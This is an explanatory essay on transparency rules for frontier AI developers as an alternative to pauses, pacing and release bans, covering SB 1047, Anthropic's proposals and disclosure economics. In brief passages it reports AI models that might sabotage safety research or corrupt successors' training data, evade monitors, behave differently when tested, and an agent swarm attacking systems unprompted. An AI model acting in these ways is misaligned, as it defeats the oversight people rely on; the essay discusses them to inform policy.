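# Transparency Requirements for AI Research as an Alternative to Restricting Development

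## What disclosure rules ask for and what they would replace

Transparency requirements for AI research oblige companies to disclose information about how they train, test and use their most capable AI models. Supporters propose them as an alternative to restrictions, which are rules that limit what a company may build, train or release. Under a pure disclosure rule, a company can build whatever it likes as long as it reports on the work. The idea has attracted people who otherwise disagree, including some who expect advanced AI to become dangerous and some who worry more about clumsy regulation.

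The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and to the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for federal law, sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations and applies the duties only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

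### How developers build a frontier model, and what outsiders see

To build a frontier model, developers and data workers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a standard format (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pretraining, the model then receives text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and has to predict the next one. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve these predictions. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes how simple the objective of predicting the next token is compared with the range of abilities it produces.

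*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their leading models. Training data and training compute were two of the four topics on which companies revealed least. The public therefore usually cannot tell what a model learned from or how much computing power its training took, although most legal definitions are based on training compute.

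After pretraining, developers keep adjusting the weights with smaller and more selective material. They show the model examples of good answers, reward it for completing tasks, and train it to refuse some requests. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the same international report. A rule that asked only about pretraining would therefore miss a growing source of capability gains. Companies mostly keep their later training methods private, but some of the intent behind them is public. Anthropic publishes the "constitution" it trains its models on, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how ChatGPT should behave. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to make this practice general in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

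Testing is the stage that outsiders see best. Developers run a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and probe it for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They tend to publish the scores, but Wan and colleagues found that they don't give enough detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill.

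In internal deployment, a company uses a model for its own work, sometimes long before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on models that do privileged work: AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A model with unintended goals, or one that an attacker had compromised, could use such a position to manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use this way, and the public record consists largely of passing remarks. Anthropic mentioned that staff had "widely used" its Mythos model during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI mentioned that researchers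 had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run.

Once a model is released, outsiders can use it directly and learn more about it than they could from any table of scores. But only the developer sees the whole pattern of use. Usage data and the model's economic effects were the other two topics on which the companies in the index disclosed least.

### What a disclosure rule has to specify

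A disclosure rule can require a developer to publish a paragraph on its website or to let regulators into its building. The substance of a rule depends on what the developer must reveal, to whom, and when.

A disclosure rule can require as little as a single fact. One rule in Ball and Kokotajlo's Foundation for American Innovation proposal would require companies to announce that a model had reached a major new capability, but not to explain how. Charnock and colleagues would ask for more about internal models: what they can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards surround them, and who inside the company may use them and under what rules. Their sample questions include how long the models run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes furthest and would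 open nearly all frontier code, documentation and experiments to anyone. It supplements a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads.

The audience for a disclosure may be the public, a regulator, or an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Many proposals would give the public a summary and the regulator or evaluator the sensitive detail. A company can then comply fully while the public learns little, so calling a practice "transparent" is unclear without specifying who receives the information.

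The timing of disclosure matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety test results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for danger at all. A disclosure duty that starts at public release also doesn't cover models a company uses only internally. For those models, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

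Much of the debate concerns three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if it is. Google, for example, uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

A system card describes a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. One of OpenAI's cards identifies its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller, faster variants of its flagship, which helps a reader infer what safety training they probably had. Developers can release a model without a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

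A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Suppose a company wants a model to write code for its next training run. Its safety case might claim that a monitoring system would catch any sabotage, and cite trials in which the model failed to evade the monitor even after researchers trained it to do so. A reader can challenge a specific part of this argument, for instance by asking whether the trials resembled real work.

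A safety case can serve disclosure or restriction, depending on who has the right to reject it. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish theirs, with redactions, so that scientists could criticize them, and gave no regulator a veto. *How to pace the US frontier*, published later by the AI Futures Project, proposes that outside assessors examine the case for a company's continued operation and estimate the risk. The government could then hold the company below a risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

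### From publication to prohibition

The policies in this debate run from almost no constraint to nearly total constraint.

| Policy | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | It decides what to publish, and may stop |
| Mandatory disclosure | It must report set facts to set audiences, but may build and release what it likes |
| Mandatory audit | It must also let an outsider check its reports or practices |
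| Power to block release | It may train a model, but the government can forbid the release |
| Pacing | It must keep the growth of capabilities slow enough for safety work to keep up |
| Pause | It must stop training beyond a stated level, for a set time or until someone meets a condition |
| Ban on large-scale research | It may not do AI research that needs large amounts of computing power |

A rule becomes a restriction when it can be used to block a model's release. Under weaker rules, a developer whose model does badly in testing must disclose this or let an auditor disclose it, but may still release the model. Licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023, is a restriction if a company needs a licence to release a model, and a stronger one if it needs a licence to train one.

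Pacing is the least familiar item. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes it from any halt to training. The AI Futures Project offers several ways to do it. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving about 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

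A pause is meant to be temporary, whereas a ban on large-scale research, the most severe option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, stops new training runs altogether. Some proposed bans are narrower. A September 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

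The order is only approximate. A government might never use a power to block releases, while a duty to publish every algorithm would expose the secrets a company's business depends on. The categories also overlap. The pacing plan with the 25 percent floor for safety research, for example, uses disclosure to enforce a restriction. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, because a regulator would struggle to tell it from ordinary capabilities work. A company gains little by counting capabilities work as safety research if its rivals can read it.

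### From the pause letter to the disclosure laws

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key actor, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not apply to other AI research or to products already on the market.

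The leading laboratories did not pause. Meanwhile, policy researchers were working on permanent rules in which disclosure would support other requirements. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They wanted safety standards, a means of enforcing them, and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing and know where to act.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which followed much the same plan. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full text to the state's attorney general on request. The bill also required developers to hire an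 independent auditor every year, starting in 2026.

SB 1047 combined disclosure and audit requirements with a limit on release. Its strictest clause would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The clause would also have barred developers from using such a model themselves for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Developers would have judged the risk themselves rather than applying for a licence, and the attorney general could have sued them for violations.

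Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using that system in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

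Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies about as well to disclosure as to restriction, because a rule for the largest models leaves out the small ones whether it requires a report or prohibits a release. His veto blocked the combined package in California but left its parts available separately. Ball and Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the bill, published their joint proposal 17 days later. It used SB 1047's whistleblower protections as a starting point and included no limit on release.

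As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union have disclosure laws. Some early backers of disclosure now want more. Anthropic, which supported the state laws, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Kokotajlo's group has drafted rules for pacing.

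## The argument for disclosure instead of a pause

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Nobody knows how dangerous frontier AI will become, or how soon.
2. The companies that build it hold most of the evidence.
3. A disclosure rule costs little, and a government can reverse it.
4. People who disagree about the risks can still agree on such a rule.

If all four hold, a government should require disclosure now and put off any decision about a pause until it has seen the evidence. Ball and Kokotajlo argued roughly this in 2024, and Anthropic did in 2025.

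### The 2024 and 2025 proposals

When they wrote their Foundation for American Innovation article, Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, and Kokotajlo had recently worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. They shared a deep uncertainty about where AI was going. Some forecasters expected the next decade of AI to matter about as much as word processing did. Others expected something like the internet, and others a new species more capable than human beings. It is hard to write one set of restrictions that suits all of these futures, so Ball and Kokotajlo asked for information first. They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

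- **Capabilities.** A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability. The announcement could go through the federal government's AI Safety Institute, which could keep the company's name private.
- **Training goals.** A company publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Users can then tell a fault from intended behaviour, and researchers can collect the faults and study them.
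- **Safety cases.** A company publishes its reasons for believing that its models won't cause a catastrophe, and scientists criticize them.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law.

Under the capability measure, each company's own safety plan would define what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan would have less to announce.

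Anthropic's argument was mainly about timing. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic wrote that industry, government and academia might need months or years to agree on safety standards and test methods, and that test methods go out of date within months, so rigid standards would be counterproductive and governments needed an interim step. Under its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a large developer would write a safety framework, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and publish it. The developer would also release a system card with each new model and certify on its website that it was following the framework. It could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it briefly justified each redaction.

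The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so they would cover an employee who exposed such a lie.

### Uncertain risks and the evidence dilemma

Experts whom Governor Newsom enlisted after vetoing SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report bases much of its case on what an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities jump suddenly it may be too late to do anything.

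Anthropic has had trouble with its own early rules. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, Amodei wrote that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter tend to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but legislatures take much longer to change a law.

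Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example of the harm that waiting can cause. Its designers built the protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, and researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not address the underlying structure. By the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to secure its foundations.

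Bommasani and colleagues recommend publication requirements, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms, which they call evidence-generating policy. These measures let a government act early without yet committing to a theory of what the danger is.

I think this is a real advantage, but a disclosure law does not avoid the dilemma completely, because it still has to list the risks that developers must report on. Anthropic's 2025 framework defined catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, plus harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' and users' intentions, but it left out cyberattacks. Less than a year later, Amodei's main example of a danger that had already arrived was the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find flaws in software. Anthropic publicized that ability, but under the framework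 it had proposed, a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet about it.

The more serious difficulty is timing, because the strategy works only if warning signs appear early enough for a legislature to act on them. Amodei himself worries that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour disclosure over a pause, because the choice also depends on how bad it would be to delay a pause that turned out to be necessary. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought large-scale harm was decades away while others thought it could come within months. Someone who takes the short estimates seriously, and thinks the harm would be irreversible, can accept that the risks are uncertain and still conclude that a pause is the cautious choice, while someone who expects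 early failures to be small and recoverable will prefer to gather evidence.

### What the companies know

Ball and Kokotajlo gave a democratic reason for closing the information gap, which would hold even if every frontier model turned out to be safe. Every frontier company had said that the public should help decide AI policy through democratic deliberation, but people can't deliberate about systems they have never heard of. A misinformed public might pass harmful laws or do nothing when action was needed. Companies might even build a system that could change the world while only their staff and a few senior officials knew about it. Ball and Kokotajlo considered such a concentration of power incompatible with republican government.

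The California report adds a historical argument. By the 1950s tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they spent years telling the public that the science was unsettled. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", wording the companies had lobbied for over stronger warnings. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

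Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share these motives. They use the cases to show that a company can know much more about a danger than the public does. But the tobacco case is also evidence against relying on disclosure alone. After the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the central fact was public, but the industry continued to shape what people believed about it. "Transparency alone is insufficient," they conclude, and they propose a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish what they know and independent parties check it. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it supports combining disclosure with outside evaluators and whistleblower protections, which is more than Anthropic's framework of the following month required.

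I would also weigh heavily one difference from the tobacco case, which is that the tobacco companies knew their products were harmful, while frontier developers often don't know how dangerous their models are. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of testing models as ad hoc, and they cite evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, in which case the results may understate the danger. A disclosure duty can bring out everything a company knows, including its doubts, but it can't supply knowledge the company lacks. The best reply is that publication lets many more people work on the problem, which was Ball and Kokotajlo's reason for wanting safety cases made public.

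### Cost, reversibility and agreement

Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation, and the proposals limit the burden on companies. Their proposal would let companies keep their methods secret. Anthropic's would have exempted smaller developers, with suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. A pause, by contrast, would delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

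The claim that disclosure is reversible is sound for safety frameworks and summaries of test results, but it weakens as the required disclosures become more technical. If a legislature repeals a duty to publish, rivals still know the training methods they have already read about. Supporters also don't want the rule to be too easy to reverse. One of Anthropic's arguments for a law was that it would stop companies from withdrawing the disclosures they were making voluntarily.

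The comparison also depends on how much each policy reduces the danger. If the danger is serious and further rules come too late, a disclosure rule that left the danger in place will have been a poor choice, however little it burdened developers.

Ball and Kokotajlo were the best early evidence that disclosure can unite people who disagree. Anthropic's support for disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois suggests that at least some of the regulated companies could accept it too. But Ball and Kokotajlo were agreeing on what to do first, and people can do that while expecting the evidence to support opposite views. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project no longer thinks disclosure is enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's current view that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

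Other researchers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), want neither a pause nor the status quo. The two expect AI to transform society slowly, because its effects can arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. If they are right, a pause would slow capabilities, which were never the bottleneck, and governments have somewhat more time to learn from disclosures than one would expect from benchmark scores.

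Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advancing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products across the economy. Fast progress in methods does not necessarily lead to fast adoption. They warn against drastic interventions premised on superintelligence, and their main policy recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail.

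I find this most convincing for harms that depend on slow-moving organizations, such as the displacement of workers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where one attacker can use a new capability long before most defenders have reorganized. Resilience still helps there, but it would have to be in place before the attack.

### Seeing a danger without stopping it

Disclosure can reveal a danger without reducing it. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, a developer that found its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would have to report the relevant test results in a system card. If the developer's own safety framework allowed it, the developer could then release the model and still comply fully.

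Advocates answer that disclosure was always meant as a first step. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that published frameworks and system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. This has partly happened. The evidence about Mythos helped persuade Amodei to ask for binding rules, and he saw growing openness among policymakers. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described legislation in the United States as largely stalled. None of the proposals from 2024 and 2025 specified which evidence should trigger which restriction, so that decision fell to whoever held power when the evidence came in.

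A second objection is that ignorance may not be the problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Many of them see the evidence every day. They wrote that each company and country is nevertheless under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

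If that diagnosis is right, the companies are failing to coordinate. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each loses ground by going first, and publishing more system cards doesn't change that. According to Stanton, Amodei made a related point about voluntary restraint when he warned that a single defecting company could endanger everyone, even if the others operated safely. Better information about rivals might even make a race worse, a possibility researchers have studied with formal models.

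Supporters of disclosure reply that coordination requires it, because a company will stop more willingly if it can check that its competitors have stopped too. The 2023 pause letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that a pause would require disclosure, not that disclosure can replace one. To verify a pause, an inspector has to know what a company's computers are doing. A safety framework published on a website would not reveal a secret training run, so the light disclosure rules of 2025 would have helped little. Evaluators working inside the company would help much more, but they would also be considerably more burdensome, and disclosure was attractive because it imposed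 little burden.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei has moved further from disclosure than any other head of a frontier company, and he has explained why at each step. In the June 2026 essay for Anthropic, he gave two reasons for having backed transparency in 2025. The first was that the form of the risks was still unclear, so binding rules might have missed them. The second was that transparency, export controls and similar measures "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers saw AI as another consumer technology. The second reason is political, and it implies that he never thought disclosure was enough.

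By June he thought the risks were clear. Mythos had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and he thought biological risks might follow soon. He proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He acknowledged that AI might one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, which would call for harsher measures, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

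That same month, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, observed that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. This suspicion is reasonable. It doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason to judge the terms of any slowdown by what Anthropic would lose under them.

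In September, Amodei went beyond testing and argued that the whole industry had to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was minor, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

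He still thought the 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand. If pacing gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk.

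Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test each model. The government can block its release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
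3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors work inside each company and check its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

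Risk assessments and embedded evaluators extend the disclosure agenda to companies' work before a release. The power to block, the waiting period and the capability thresholds are restrictions. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical response.

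Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He no longer gives uncertainty about the risks as a reason, though the case for disclosure began with it. Someone could therefore accept the 2025 argument for disclosure but reject his present argument against a pause, or vice versa.

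### The six-week delay and its critics

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if necessary. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

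Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading.

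Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These judgements are compatible because six weeks is a long time for a company to fall behind its competitors, but the delay has less effect on overall progress when Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during the pause in pretraining and other companies don't pause.

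The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. All of these estimates are highly uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. On these estimates, the waiting period Amodei proposes would add much less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

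Some critics think slowing down is the wrong remedy. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and repeated that the driver has to stop the car. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field so that rivals copy its safety practices, because leading on capabilities also pushes rivals to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

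Parekh recalls that several technology leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, endorsed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the more detailed proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree largely over how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. He also puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and hopes that export controls and better security will protect it. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than any lead the United States could hold, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed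 and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, as slowly as they could without losing.

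## How publishing information changes what companies do

Under a disclosure rule, a company can publish its report and carry on as before. If it does change, it's usually because someone read the report and responded in a way the company cares about, such as buying elsewhere, suing, or writing a stricter law. The effect of a disclosure rule therefore depends on whether people who can influence the company understand the report and act on it.

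### From information to action

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this chain the action cycle. They studied eighteen disclosure policies, from corporate accounts to food labels, and found that a policy can fail even when people respond to it. Suppose a government tries to reduce heart disease by making manufacturers print nutrition facts on cookie packets. The policy succeeds only if shoppers end up with better diets, but they may ignore the label and keep choosing by price and taste. They may also switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or eat so many of the healthier ones that they gain nothing.

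People use new information when it helps them with a choice they already face, reaches them when they are making that choice, and is easy to understand. US employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983. In one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers could understand only about 60 percent of the sheets' contents. Even workers who understood a sheet might be unwilling to change jobs or unable to persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

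The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the Bush administration introduced in 2002 were easy to read but of little use. Few Americans knew what sort of attack a colour referred to, and the advice for red, the highest level, included staying tuned to TV or radio. An AI company's announcement that its model has crossed a "critical capability level" may be of similarly little use to the public, because most people have no decision that depends on it.

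Specialists can sometimes use disclosed information on the public's behalf. A 1975 law made American banks disclose their mortgage lending, and the data eventually covered race, gender, income and neighbourhood. An individual borrower could do little with the data, but economists and community groups used it to document racial discrimination. Advocacy groups then pressed banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. Fung and colleagues think a simple grade works when experts agree and readers want the same thing from the information. When knowledge is changing quickly or experts dispute it, a grade confuses people, and often only specialists can use the detailed data. Frontier AI fits the second description, so its disclosures will probably need expert readers.

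Experts can also overestimate what they have learned. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticize the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. Frontier models are an extreme case, because a researcher can read every weight in a model and still be unable to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### The case against mandated disclosure

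The American law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) think mandated disclosure usually fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they blame the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, most of all, readers' limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014), introducing their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His examples include fine print and the online terms that people click through.

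Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and then work out what would help. This challenges the idea of disclosure as an easy first step, because a legislature that feels it has dealt with a danger by passing a disclosure law may put off a better response.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that critics of disclosure mandates overreach and ignore many cases in which mandates seem to work. For AI, their criticism is strongest against documents written for the general public, which has little time to read them. A regulator or an embedded evaluator is paid to read, and can ask questions when a document is unclear. That removes much of the problem with readers, but a company still has little incentive to report candidly on itself.

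### When silence gives a company away

Companies sometimes reveal unflattering facts even when the law doesn't require it, because readers draw conclusions from silence. Economists call this effect unravelling. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom were the first to study it, both in 1981.

In a simple example, five firms have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Readers know the five scores but not which firm has which, so they judge each firm that doesn't publish its score by the average of all the firms that don't. Publishing a score is free, and no firm can lie about its score.

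If five firms score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 and none publishes its score, readers rate each of them at the average, 50. The firm at 90 does better by publishing, and once it does, the average of the other four falls to 40. The firm at 70 then publishes, which lowers the average of the rest to 30. The firm at 50 publishes next, leaving an average of 20, so the firm at 30 publishes too. Readers can then infer that the last firm scores 10, even though it hasn't published.

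The result changes if publishing also harms a firm, perhaps by taking staff time or revealing secrets that rivals can use. Suppose the harm equals a loss of 15 points. The firms at 90 and 70 would end up with 75 and 55, so both would still prefer publishing to a rating of 50. The firm at 50 would end up with 35, which beats the average of 30 among the three firms that remain. But the firm at 30 would end up with only 15 by publishing, compared with 20 if it stayed silent alongside the firm at 10.

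If publishing loses a firm 35 points, only the firm at 90 publishes. The firm at 70 would end up with 35 by publishing, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent, which is the average score of the silent firms. Readers then rate the most dangerous of the five firms at 40, four times its true score.

Both results in which a firm loses points by publishing assume that the firms start out silent and that readers begin with no particular suspicion. If readers already assumed any silent firm was the worst one, the firm at 30 would publish and lose 15 points, because the remaining 15 is still better than the 10 it would get by staying silent.

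A legal duty to disclose is most useful when disclosure is expensive. If disclosure costs 35 points, the duty could bring out four scores that readers would otherwise never see. But the fine for staying silent has to be large. While the other firms stay silent, the firm with a score of 10 has a rating of 40. Disclosing would lower its rating by 30 points and cost it another 35, so it would lose less by paying any fine worth less than 65 points.

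The law also has to punish lying. Otherwise the firm at 10 could claim a 90, every other firm could do the same, and readers would be back to guessing 50. If readers believed the lie, the firm would gain 80 points, so an auditor who caught one such lie in four would need a penalty of more than 320 points to deter it.

Finally, readers have to notice when a firm hasn't published information. If they assume that a silent firm is average, the firms at 10 and 30 can stay silent even when publishing is free.

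Unreliable tests give companies another way to hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell a concealed failure from an inconclusive test. Frontier developers are in a similar position because their testing methods are immature. Requiring them to run specified tests and publish every result, including the inconclusive ones, would make failures harder to conceal.

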